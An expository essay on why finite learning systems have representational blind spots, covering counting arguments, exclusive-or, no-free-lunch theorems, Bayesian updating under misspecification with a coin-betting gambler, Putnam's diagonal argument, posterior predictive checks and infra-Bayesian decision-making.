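# Blind spots in finite learning systems: why no limited model can represent every possibility, and what outside testing can do about it

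## What finite systems leave out, and the proof by counting

A learning system, or learner, is anything that changes its behaviour in response to data: a spam filter, a language model, a household robot, a scientist revising a theory. Every real learner has limited memory. Most also work with a limited vocabulary, such as the list of animals a photo classifier can name, or the set of hypotheses to which a statistical program assigns probabilities. Whatever falls outside those limits is a blind spot. Statisticians call this problem misspecification. Economists know part of it from Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty, and philosophers of science discuss theories that nobody has yet conceived. Blind spots are hard to deal with in all these fields because they rarely come with a warning. A photo classifier with no category for foxes, for example,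 labels a fox "dog", often with a high score.

Every finite learner has blind spots, and the mathematical proof takes a few lines. It is harder to say how much this matters, because the proof also covers many possibilities that no one would want a machine to learn.

A learner consists of a program that stays the same during training and a memory that training adjusts. A *category* is one of the answers on the program's list. In a neural network, the memory holds *parameters*, which are numbers, sometimes billions of them, that multiply and shift the signals passing through the network. With its memory set to particular values, the system computes one *function*, a rule that pairs every possible input with an output. The *model class* (textbooks often say "hypothesis class") is the set of all functions the system can compute across the possible settings of its memory. A *representational blind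 spot* is a function outside the model class, which the learner cannot reach with any amount of data. A learner is *misspecified* when the true function is outside its model class. A *learned blind spot* is a function inside the class that the learner's data or training did not lead it to.

### Counting functions against bits

A simple task is to answer a yes/no question based on n yes/no facts. Three facts about a patient, such as whether they have a fever, a cough and a rash, can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways, and n facts can combine in 2^n ways. A function assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are 2^(2^n) possible functions: 16 for two facts, 256 for three, 65,536 for four, and more than four billion for five.

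A learner with b bits of adjustable memory has 2^b possible memory settings, because each bit has two states. Each setting gives one function, and several settings may give the same one, so the model class contains at most 2^b functions. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n binary inputs. If b is smaller than 2^n, then 2^b is smaller than 2^(2^n), and at least one of these functions lies outside the class.

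The limit also applies to networks of present-day size. Suppose a network has a trillion parameters of 16 bits each. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024) notes that multiplying the number of parameters by the bits per parameter gives an estimate of a network's total size, which here is 16 trillion bits. Representing every yes/no function on 44 yes/no inputs takes one bit for each of the 2^44 input combinations, or about 17.6 trillion bits. The network is 1.6 trillion bits short, so it can compute at most one in 2^(1.6 trillion) of these functions. Even a black-and-white picture of seven by seven dots has 49 inputs, and a network would need about 35 trillion 16-bit parameters to cover every way of sorting such pictures into two groups. Each further dot doubles the requirement. With 43 inputs or fewer, the count no longer proves a gap, but it does not rule one out,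 since many settings of the parameters may produce the same function.

The bound holds however the program works. More running time or scratch space does not raise it, because the answer still depends only on the input and the initial setting. Randomness inside the program does not raise it either, because taking the most frequent answer to each input still gives one function per setting. A database that the system can consult adds its own bits to b, and the same count applies to the larger total.

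Real networks seem to store much less than their memory would allow. The experiments in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) covered hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. On random data, which can only be memorised, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the figure at about 0.8 for another family of networks. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits when a network met each fact 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it met each fact 100 times. As the last two figures show, the amount stored depends on training, so these experiments may understate what the model class can hold. The differences hardly affect the counting argument, because the number of functions grows so fast with the number of inputs. If 3.6 bits held for a trillion parameters,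 far outside the measured range, the threshold would drop from 44 inputs to 42. At 0.8 bits, a twentieth of the full memory, it would drop to 40.

### Exclusive-or

The counting proof shows that some function is missing but doesn't identify it. For a simple enough learner, we can identify one. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total is above zero. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, worked this way. A linear classifier cannot represent exclusive-or, the function that answers yes when exactly one of two inputs is on, like a staircase light with a switch at each end.

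Write the inputs as 0 or 1, the weights as w1 and w2, and the constant as c. To compute exclusive-or, the classifier has to satisfy four conditions:

- both inputs off, answer no: c < 0
- only the first on, answer yes: w1 + c > 0
- only the second on, answer yes: w2 + c > 0
- both on, answer no: w1 + w2 + c < 0

Adding the two "yes" conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2c > 0. Adding the two "no" conditions gives w1 + w2 + 2c < 0. No numbers can satisfy both. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) gives a version of this proof, credits it to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 work, and adds that even the best linear classifier gets one of the four cases wrong. Such a classifier cannot get its error below a quarter, however many times it is trained on all four cases with correct labels.

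Mathematicians have counted the functions that linear classifiers can compute. The entry *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists the totals. Dividing each total by the number of possible functions gives the share that linear classifiers can compute.

| Yes/no inputs | All yes/no functions | Computable by a linear classifier | Share |
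|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 94,572 | 0.002% |

On two inputs the missing pair is exclusive-or and its opposite, "both the same".

Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, showed that for large n, specifying one of the functions that a single threshold unit with n inputs can compute takes n² − log2(n!) + 1 bits, with a vanishing error. For 44 inputs that is about 1,760 bits, whereas an arbitrary function takes 17.6 trillion. Memory does not cause this limit, since the proof allows the weights any number of digits. So 2^b is only an upper bound on the size of the model class, and the form of the program can keep the class far smaller.

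### A network that gains nothing from more units

A second layer of units lets a network compute exclusive-or, and in most networks adding more units enlarges the model class further. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, built an exception, a two-layer network whose model class they could write down exactly. Its tasks use arithmetic that starts again from zero after 96, like a clock with 97 hours. Given two numbers a and b, the network must output a + 2b, a times b, or some other combination. It receives each number as a point on a circle. Each hidden unit (an element between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the two points, x and y, and raises that sum to a power k, which is the same for all units.

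For k = 2, expanding the square of (w1·x + w2·y) gives the terms x², xy and y², with coefficients that depend on the weights. Adding another unit changes the amounts of these terms but introduces no new ones. For any k there are k + 1 such terms, whereas a network able to compute every function of the two clock numbers would need 97 × 97 = 9,409. With only these terms available, the network can compute a rule of the form ma + nb, where m and n are non-negative whole numbers whose sum is at most k, only if m + n equals k. With k = 3, for example, it can compute a + 2b but not a + b. It cannot compute the product ab for any k below 97.

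Kam and colleagues prove that, for a task outside the class, the training error stays above a floor that does not depend on the number of hidden units. They conclude that 10,000 units perform no better than 10. They inferred this from the theorem and did not test it, since all the reported runs used 128 units. The 585 runs covered 39 tasks, five values of k and three random starting points. The theory predicted failure in 510 runs, and all 510 failed, with accuracy that stayed near one in 97 even on the training examples. It predicted success in the other 75, and 74 succeeded.

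The exception was a run on a + 5b, a rule inside the model class. When the researchers repeated it with more training steps and a limit on the size of each adjustment, the network learned the rule. This run had a learned blind spot and the other 510 had representational ones, but the failures looked alike on the first pass. The same difficulty appeared in a second experiment, which used a more ordinary network that can memorise all 39 tasks when unconstrained. The researchers forced its signals through a narrow channel and trained it on clock addition. With a channel of one or two numbers, it could not fit even the training examples. With four or eight, it fitted them but got new ones wrong throughout its 50,000 training steps. With sixteen or more, it found the general rule after a delay. Failure on the training examples is good evidence of a representational gap if it persists through longer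 and more careful training, but failure on new examples alone does not show which kind of blind spot is responsible.

Nobody would choose the power-taking network for practical work, and its inventors present it as an extreme case. Its limits also depend on how the numbers are encoded. When the researchers let the network learn its own encoding instead of using points on a circle, it learned 38 of the 39 tasks but still failed at ab.

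### One number with endless digits

The proof counts bits. Had it counted parameters, it would have been false. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, reproduces any dataset to any desired accuracy with a formula that has a single adjustable number, α:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a value in the dataset and τ is the number of binary digits of accuracy. With suitable values of α, the formula can produce drawings of animals, small colour pictures or a recording of a voice saying "Hello world".

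Boué starts from a cruder version of the trick that is easier to follow. If the data are two values, 0.101 and 0.011 in binary, writing their digits one after the other gives 0.101011. The first three digits after the point give back the first value. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left. Doubling three times, and each time dropping any digit that crosses the point, leaves 0.011, the second value. A longer number can hold more values in the same way.

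So the single parameter contains the whole dataset, digit by digit. Boué estimates that 50 values of 8 bits each take 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, and that 1,000 values take about 2,400 digits. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps far fewer. The formula also predicts nothing beyond its data. After the last stored value, it returns whatever digits happen to follow. An analogue device with a continuously variable voltage is limited too, because noise restricts how many voltages it can tell apart, and the logarithm of that number is how many bits it can store. Unlimited precision helps only a program that can read out the digits. The linear classifier cannot, so even unlimited digits would not let it represent exclusive-or.

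### Networks that grow with the target

Textbooks call neural networks "universal approximators", which sounds like a flat contradiction of the counting proof. The theorem behind the phrase concerns continuous functions on a closed and bounded region. For every such function, and for every margin of error above zero, there is a network with one hidden layer that stays within the margin everywhere, provided that the operation inside each unit is not a polynomial. (Raising to a power is a polynomial, so the network for clock arithmetic falls outside the theorem.)

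For any given target and error margin, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network exists, but it does not provide one network that works for all targets. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal Plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* that with a single hidden layer, the number of units grows like (1/ε)^n, where ε is the permitted error and n the number of inputs. Halving the error therefore multiplies the width by about a thousand for ten inputs, and by 17.6 trillion for 44. Deep networks do much better on very smooth targets. In either case, the guarantee applies to an infinite family of networks of increasing size, but a trained network is only one member of that family and has its own limits.

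### Learners that add their own categories

A learner might create new categories itself when the old ones fail. Some statistical programs already add groups as needed to fit the data. Windridge (2015), in *On the Intrinsic Limits to Representationally-Adaptive Machine-Learning*, doubts that such programs can fundamentally change how they represent the world. He argues that a program would not switch on its own from describing a scene as coloured pixels to describing it as objects with positions, unless its builders had already given it the capacity to represent objects.

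His own proposal is to build new categories on old ones that the learner can test. For example, a robot that knows solid objects by touch might discover, by fumbling about, that one object can fit inside another. It forms the category "container" and tries putting things into candidate containers. It keeps the category if the new word shortens its overall description of what it can do. If the world held only one container, or if the robot could not learn to tell containers from other objects, it would not keep the category. The scheme makes clear what testing a category means, but it relies on a bottom layer, here touch, that the robot does not question.

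Adding categories changes b but does not remove the bound, because the learner still has a finite number of bits at any given moment, and the proof applies to that number. A learner with unlimited memory would have no permanent blind spot of the counting kind, since with enough time and storage it could copy down any finite table of answers. Physical learners have limited memory, however, and one can take b to be the largest memory they will ever have.

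Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that a learner can never determine by itself whether its current categories are good enough. Any procedure for judging them has its own finite list of things to examine and its own standard of adequacy, so the same doubt applies to that procedure, and to any procedure for judging it. The paper presents only this argument, with no experiments, and Fauriat discloses that a language model wrote its prose. But the core of the argument also follows from counting. Joining a checker with c bits to a learner with b bits produces a system with b + c bits, whose model class contains at most 2^(b + c) functions. The regress therefore rules out a final certificate of completeness. Checking can still be useful, because a checker with different categories may detect exactly what the learner lacks, and Fauriat accepts that some sets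 of categories are demonstrably better than others for a given problem.

### Missing functions without a pattern

One can accept this argument and still think it matters little, because nearly all of the 2^(2^n) functions look like a long series of coin tosses, and nobody wants to learn them.

Exact mathematics supports the objection. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and a string has a pattern to the extent that this program is shorter than the string. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, recall that at most a fraction 2^(1 − k) of all strings of a given length can be compressed by k bits or more. Fewer than one in a million can be compressed by even 21 bits. Real-world data are much more compressible. The researchers compressed the labels of standard image collections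 and ordinary tables far below the size that random labels would allow. They also converted tables about airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, and networks designed for photographs found real regularities in them.

They also prove that on random labels, a model that takes K bits to describe can beat guessing by at most about K/n bits per label, averaged over n labels. For a 16-trillion-bit network and all the combinations of 50 yes/no inputs, the advantage is at most 0.014 bits per label, compared with one bit for full knowledge. The network misses nearly all the information in the labels, but no user would ever notice.

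A simple, useful function can be missing even though nearly all missing functions are worthless. Exclusive-or and multiplication on a clock each have a one-line description, yet each is missing from the model class of a learner that people have built. The objection does show that counting proves that gaps exist but not whether they matter. To show that a gap matters, one has to look at a particular learner and find something valuable that it cannot represent.

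Writers on this subject often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, and often claim more than it proves. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate it with bowls of oats in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. The bowls differ in three yes/no features, so there are eight kinds, each either tasty or not. A learner finds out about six kinds and must guess the other two, for which there are four possibilities. Whatever the learner guesses, it will be entirely right in one, entirely wrong in one, and half right in two. Its average error across the four possibilities is one half, and so is that of every other learner, including one that ignores the data.

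The general theorem is that any rule for turning data into conclusions has an expected error of one half on inputs outside the training set, averaged over all possible truths with equal weight. The equal weighting is essential, as are the restrictions to yes/no answers, right-or-wrong scoring and unseen inputs. The theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited storage. The learner at breakfast can represent all 256 possibilities for the oats, but six examples do not single one out, so the theorem bears on learned blind spots.

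The equal weighting has drawn most of the criticism. Giving every truth the same weight assumes that past examples carry no information about new ones, which would make learning impossible from the start. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find that Wolpert never justified this assumption, and they defend a weaker claim that doesn't need it. For every rule that works from data alone, they argue, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. Learners can still improve under this claim. They cite Gordon Belot's results on prediction, in which for every learner there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in other situations too, so there is always a better learner. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion from Wolpert's side, with a formula in which a learner's success depends on how well it is "aligned" with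 the actual world.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a preference for simple explanations succeeds on all structured problems under reasonable assumptions. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. If they are right, one general bias could work for every problem people care about. But no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a finite machine has to use an approximation, which has its own model class.

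### Four kinds of error

A possibility that a model class cannot represent does no harm until it occurs. The effect then depends on which part of the system imposes the limit.

A system that is limited in how it describes its inputs can give different inputs the same code. For example, a unit that responds only to the sum of two inputs gives the same output whether only the first is on or only the second. Chen and colleagues call the general case "orthogonal blindness": a network that measures its input along a single direction gives the same output for any two inputs that differ only at right angles to that direction. They also show that such a network can perfectly fit any finite list of distinct examples when each target is one number, because there is always a direction along which those examples all differ. A perfect training score is therefore not evidence that a network is free of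 this blindness.

A system with a limited list of answers has to put every input into one of its known categories, even an input that belongs in none of them. A program that sorts handwritten marks into the digits 0 to 9 will label the letter B as a digit, perhaps 8.

A program can also become confident in a wrong hypothesis. If it divides 100% of its belief among a list of hypotheses, it must raise its belief in some when data lower its belief in others. If all the hypotheses are false, its belief still adds up to 100%, and more data can concentrate that belief on whichever one fits least badly. The program's margin of error does not widen to account for the missing possibility, which, in Fauriat's phrase, "does not appear at all".

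Finally, a system may be unable to produce some right answers, whatever the input. Suppose the last step of a network produces two numbers and always makes the second twice the first. No input will produce the pair (1, 1). Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a restricted output layer confines all answers to a flat slice of the possible ones. Search engines that represent documents as short lists of numbers face a related limit on the sets of results they can return. Rephrasing a question won't help if the system can't produce the right answer.

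## A coin-predicting learner whose hypotheses exclude the truth

A program that divides all its belief among false hypotheses can become certain of one of them. The simplest example is a gambler who watches a coin, predicts its flips and bets on them. Her arithmetic is always correct, so any failure comes from the hypotheses she left out.

The learner uses Bayes' rule. Before the first flip, she gives each hypothesis a probability, called its *prior*. After each flip, she multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the chance it gave to the outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose she considers only two kinds of coin, one that lands heads with probability 0.45 and one that lands heads with probability 0.9, and gives each a prior of one half. If the first flip is heads, the products are in the ratio 0.45 to 0.9, so the probabilities become one third and two thirds. If the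 next flip is tails, she multiplies these by 0.55 and 0.1 and rescales, which gives 73% for the 0.45 coin and 27% for the 0.9 coin.

A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because zero times any number is zero, so the learner can learn the truth only if she gave it some positive probability in advance, however small. As *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains, a prior that does this has a *grain of truth*, and the learner is then in a *realizable* setting. In that setting, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that her predictions will approach the true probabilities of what she goes on to observe, but the guarantee does not apply without the grain of truth.

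The gambler cannot tell from the inside that the guarantee of reaching the truth no longer holds. Joseph Doob published a theorem in 1949 showing that, under mild conditions, a Bayesian's belief will settle on the truth with probability 1, but that probability comes from her own prior. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, point out that a learner whose prior excludes the truth still takes the theorem to apply, and gives probability zero to any data on which it would fail. For such a learner, they write, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known".

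### Certainty about the wrong coin

Now let the coin really land heads 70% of the time, so that both of the gambler's hypotheses are false. The statistician Robert Berk worked out what happens in such cases. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions belief ends up inside a particular set of hypotheses, which depends on the model, the prior and the actual source of the data. These are the hypotheses closest to the truth, where closeness means a small *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a coin with true heads probability q and a hypothesis that puts it at p, the divergence is

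D = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is computed by dividing each outcome's true probability by the probability the hypothesis gave it, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. It is zero if the hypothesis is exactly right and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses exclude the truth typically settles on those with the smallest divergence, and Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a version of this result for models too rich for any finite list of parameters to describe.

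For the 70% coin, the divergence is 0.127 nats for the 0.45 hypothesis and 0.154 nats for the 0.9 hypothesis, so the gambler moves towards 0.45. According to Gelman and Shalizi, the probability of a hypothesis after n flips is approximately its prior multiplied by e^(−n × excess), where the excess is its divergence minus the smallest divergence among her hypotheses. The 0.9 hypothesis has an excess of 0.026 nats. If exactly 700 of the first 1,000 flips are heads, her odds in favour of the 0.45 hypothesis are about 240 billion to one.

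She then bets on tails at even odds. She expects to gain 10 cents for each dollar she stakes, but she loses 40 cents on average.

Updating favours 0.45 even though 0.9 is closer to the true value of 0.7 and would have led her to bet on heads and win. The hypothesis of 0.9 gives tails only one chance in ten, so every tail shifts the odds by a factor of 5.5 towards 0.45, while every head shifts them by only a factor of 2 towards 0.9. These shifts cancel if 71.1% of the flips are heads. If the coin's heads probability had been 0.72, she would have become certain of 0.9, and she would have won money with an equally false belief. Gelman and Shalizi make the general point that the hypothesis that updating selects may be far from the truth on the quantity that matters to the user, and may not even give the best predictions.

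Berk's theorem concerns the long run, which takes many flips to reach in this example because the true share of heads is so close to the dividing line. After 1,000 flips there is still nearly one chance in four that the gambler favours 0.9, and she will usually be more than 99% sure of whichever hypothesis she favours. After 10,000 flips the chance that she favours 0.9 is below 1%.

If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, her belief may never settle. Berk gave an example in which it doesn't converge in any sense. This can happen with a fair coin if a gambler allows only 0.3 and 0.7 as the chance of heads. Her odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails, and a lead of ten, which is ordinary after 100 flips, makes her favour 0.7 by about 4,800 to one. A fair coin's lead never stops switching between heads and tails, so she will keep alternating between being almost certain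 of one hypothesis and almost certain of the other.

### Every bias, but not every sequence

The obvious remedy is to allow every bias from 0 to 1. If the gambler starts with all of them equally likely, Bayes' rule reduces to a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace found in the eighteenth century. After h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

With any coin of fixed bias, this number approaches the true bias, and the gambler is no longer misspecified about such coins. But she still assumes that the flips are independent and that the bias never changes, and many sequences break these assumptions.

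*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives two such sequences. In the first, heads and tails strictly alternate. Laplace's rule approaches one half, which is the best any fixed bias can do, but the gambler is treating each flip as a toss-up when its outcome was certain in advance. The second sequence consists of runs that double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. Here the rule's estimate never settles. After the first ten runs there have been 341 heads and 682 tails, so the rule gives tails a probability of about two thirds, but the next 1,024 flips are all heads. The rule keeps favouring tails for the first 341 of these. By the end of the run it gives heads a probability of about two thirds, just before 2,048 tails. Guessing that each flip will match the previous one would be wrong only once per run.

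Berk's theorem gives no help with the doubling runs, because the share of heads has no long-run value for a hypothesis to be close to. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, report that the best general result they could find for Bayesian prediction without a grain of truth also assumes a source of data whose long-run averages settle down. (Diffractor is an online name, and Vanessa is the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy.)

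### A sequence that defeats any given predictor

The gambler could keep adding patterns to her list, starting with alternation and doubling runs, but no program can make the list complete. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to find a formal logic that would measure how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam proved that no such method can both be carried out by a computer and eventually detect every pattern that a computer could generate.

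*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves in a few lines that no program can learn to predict every sequence of coin flips that a computer can generate. Suppose a program reads the flips so far and outputs a probability for the next one. The first flip in the sequence is an outcome to which the program, run on the empty sequence, gives a probability of one half or less. Each later flip is chosen the same way, by running the program on the flips so far. A computer can generate this sequence because each step only requires running the program. Yet the program never gives more than one half to the outcome that comes next, so it never learns the pattern.

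The construction is easy to carry out by hand for Laplace's rule. At the start both outcomes have probability one half, and we can choose heads. The rule then gives heads probability two thirds, so we choose tails. After one head and one tail, the probabilities return to one half, and we choose heads again. The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule therefore strictly alternates between heads and tails, which makes it about the simplest sequence after a constant one.

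Putnam's argument applies even to a program with unlimited memory and unlimited time for each prediction, whereas the counting proof needs a limit on memory. But Putnam's proof builds a different sequence for each program, and producing that sequence requires doing everything the program does. The weather is unlikely to produce such a sequence for a large, elaborate predictor, but an opponent with a copy of the program could generate it.

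Bayesian learners can still come close to universality, as measured by *log loss*, the usual score for probability forecasts. The loss on a flip is −log2 of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome, so it is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was one half, and 2 bits if it was one quarter. Sterkenburg proves that if a learner mixes several predictors and gives one of them a starting weight w, its total loss never exceeds that predictor's loss by more than −log2 w. If the gambler gives one thousandth of her prior to "strict alternation, heads first", she will lose at most 10 bits in all on a sequence that follows this pattern, however long it lasts. Laplace's rule alone loses 103 bits in the first 100 flips.

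A mixture that gives positive weight to every computable predictor would do nearly as well as any of them on every sequence. But no computer can run this mixture, because if one could, Putnam's construction would defeat it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a related scheme, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous. It enlarges the class of probability assignments to include some that a program can only approximate from below, with estimates that keep improving but no way of telling how good they are. This larger class contains a universal member, but that member's predictions are ratios of quantities approximated from below, and approximations to a ratio can get worse before they get better. Anyone who wants a forecast has to stop the approximation somewhere. Sterkenburg observes that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the forecasts are computable and no longer universal. Without such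 a rule, it is hard to see how anyone could follow the method.

Logicians meet the same obstacle when they assign probabilities to sentences instead of sequences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, look for a computable prior over a language that contains arithmetic, which scientists need to state their hypotheses. The best-known framework gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. If arithmetic could define such a prior, it could also define its own truths, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues replace truth with provability in the rules for probabilities. Arithmetic can define some of the resulting priors, but no program can compute them.

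### What the gambler's own score reveals

The problem is more serious because a misspecified learner cannot tell that something is wrong, even when the evidence is plain. The gambler who is sure of 0.45 expects a log loss of 0.993 bits per flip, but with the 70% coin she loses 1.065. Over 1,000 flips the difference comes to 72 bits, about sixteen times the standard deviation that her own belief implies. Bayes' rule only moves belief between 0.45 and 0.9, and the flips favor 0.45. It doesn't compare her actual loss with the loss she expected, so somebody has to add that comparison.

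On strict alternation, even comparing expected with actual loss can fail to reveal the error. A predictor fixed at one half has an expected loss of exactly 1 bit per flip and loses exactly that whatever comes up, so its score is the same for alternation as for a fair coin. Laplace's rule gets close to this behaviour as the flips accumulate. Starting afresh, it loses 103.0 bits in 100 alternating flips, about 3 more than its forecasts implied, because whenever it gives one outcome a higher probability, the other comes up. Its forecasts imply a standard deviation of less than 1 bit, so a gambler who kept careful records could take the surplus as a clue that something was wrong. But the surplus grows slowly, reaching only about 6.5 bits after 10,000 flips, when the average loss per flip is almost exactly the 1 bit she expected.

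The doubling runs are even more misleading. Over many runs, Laplace's rule loses only 0.92 bits a flip, less than the roughly 0.97 implied by its own probabilities. A gambler who watched for worse-than-expected scores would therefore conclude that nothing was wrong.

A different statistic, the number of times an outcome differs from the one before, exposes both sequences. In 100 flips of a fair coin there are 99 neighbouring pairs, and on average 49.5 of them differ, with a standard deviation of about 5. Strict alternation gives 99 switches, about ten standard deviations above that average. The doubling runs give 9 switches in the first 1,023 flips, while independent flips with the same share of heads would give about 450.

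But someone has to think of counting switches, and the count would miss a sequence that repeats two heads and two tails. That sequence has 49 switches in 100 flips, almost exactly the number expected from a fair coin. She could catch it by comparing each flip with the one two places earlier, since the two always differ. Any finite list of statistics leaves some patterns undetected, for the reason Fauriat gives about checkers in general.

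Betting can reveal a failure that log loss misses. Suppose the gambler gives each outcome a probability of one half, and an opponent offers her 2-to-1 odds on whichever she likes, so she wins $2 if she is right and loses $1 if she is wrong. She expects to gain 50 cents per bet. But the opponent controls the coin, can predict her choice, and picks the other outcome each time. After 100 rounds she expects to be up $50, give or take $15, but she is down $100. Her log loss is still exactly 1 bit per round, because a forecast of one half gives the same loss whichever outcome follows. Her balance reflects the opponent's choices because each bet commits her to one side. If she used Laplace's rule and bet on the favourite, the opponent's choices could again strictly alternate.

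She can see from her losses that her model is wrong, but she has no reason within the model to stop betting. Under every hypothesis on her list, the next flip is independent of her bet, so with a probability of one half and 2-to-1 odds, the next bet looks as good as the first. A sensible person would walk away long before round 100, but to do so she would have to consider that her opponent is predicting her bets, a possibility her prior doesn't include.

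### Comparing simulated data with real data

Statisticians have turned this kind of outside scrutiny into a routine, *posterior predictive checking*. The analyst fits a model to the data, then uses the fitted model to generate many imaginary datasets of the same size. She chooses a statistic T, computes it on each imaginary dataset, and looks at where the real value falls. If y stands for the real data and y_rep for an imaginary dataset, a numerical summary is

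Pr(T(y_rep) > T(y) | y)

which is the share of imaginary datasets with a larger value than the real one. With T as the number of switches, Laplace's rule fails at once on 100 alternating flips, since its simulations hardly ever produce anything near 99. With T as the number of heads it passes easily, because 50 heads is just what the fitted model produces. For the gambler who is sure of 0.45, the number of heads is enough: her simulations give about 450 heads in 1,000 flips, and the real coin gave 700.

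Gelman and Shalizi, who defend the method, prefer graphs to single numbers, and they describe using them in a study of American voters. Their first model gave each state its own baseline support for the Republicans but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted the model's curves against average survey responses for each state, the curves did not fit. They then let the effect of income vary between states, and found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election this model also failed, especially when they tried to include ethnic groups, so they allowed for curves that bend and even reverse. They believed that all of these models were false, and they never calculated the probability that one of them was true.

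With enough data, any model in social science will fail some test, so failure alone is uninformative. Gelman and Shalizi therefore use checks to learn how a model fails and whether the failure undermines the conclusions someone wants to draw from it. A check also doesn't require a rival hypothesis, and it can reveal that every hypothesis on the list is inadequate. Updating can never do this, because the probabilities on the list always add up to 1.

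The analyst must choose which statistic to check, and a model that passes has passed only for that statistic. Passing also means little if a false model would probably have passed too. Statisticians disagree about whether these checks are powerful enough to be useful, and about how to strengthen them. A failed check also doesn't supply the missing hypothesis. In the voter study, political scientists looking at a graph came up with the idea that income might matter differently in different states. Adding a hypothesis called "none of the above" to the prior doesn't solve this problem either, because the analyst would have to say how probable it makes the data.

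### Sets of probabilities

Another response is to let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. Vanessa Kosoy and several collaborators have developed a theory of such hypotheses called *infra-Bayesianism*. Diffractor and Kosoy give the example "every other bit is a 0", which doesn't specify the remaining bits or even how probable a 1 is among them. Mathematically, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which every other bit is a 0. A learner might be able to find and use such a property even in a world too complicated for it to describe in full.

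To make a decision with a set of distributions, the learner looks at the worst of them. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define the expected value of a payoff f under a set Ψ as

E_Ψ[f] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[f]

that is, the lowest of the ordinary expected values that the distributions in the set give. The learner then takes the action for which this lowest value is highest. The set has to be closed, which means that it includes its own boundary, and convex, which means that it contains every mixture of its members.

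The gambler could use a single hypothesis of this kind, that the chance of heads on each flip is between 45% and 90% and may change from flip to flip. The 70% coin fits this hypothesis. At even odds, the worst-case average loss is 10 cents for a dollar bet on heads and 80 cents for a dollar bet on tails. Not betting loses nothing, so she doesn't bet. She avoids the 40 cents a round she was losing on tails, but also gives up the 40 cents a round she could have made on heads.

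*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the idea to a betting game against a skilled predictor. The predictor chooses one of two yes/no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. The player may answer or decline, winning $1.10 if right and losing $1 if wrong. A Bayesian who thinks the choice of question is unrelated to his errors expects to gain 5 cents by answering. But he has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both questions, and the predictor always picks one he would get wrong if there is one, so he actually loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian player's set of hypotheses includes every possible rule for choosing the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, some rule in the set makes her lose on average, so she declines.

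Declining would be a poor policy if the predictor were choosing at random, and choosing by the worst case can seem too timid. Appel and Kosoy partly answer this objection. Several set-valued hypotheses, some looser than others, can be true of the same world. A learner with a good guarantee for every hypothesis in its class will, over time, earn at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. So if the class also includes the hypothesis that questions come at random, and that hypothesis is true, the learner can come to profit from it. They suggest a household robot as an application. Fixed probabilities describe well enough how objects move when the robot pushes them, but the people in the house have to be described by a set of distributions, since they may respond to the robot in ways that nobody can predict.

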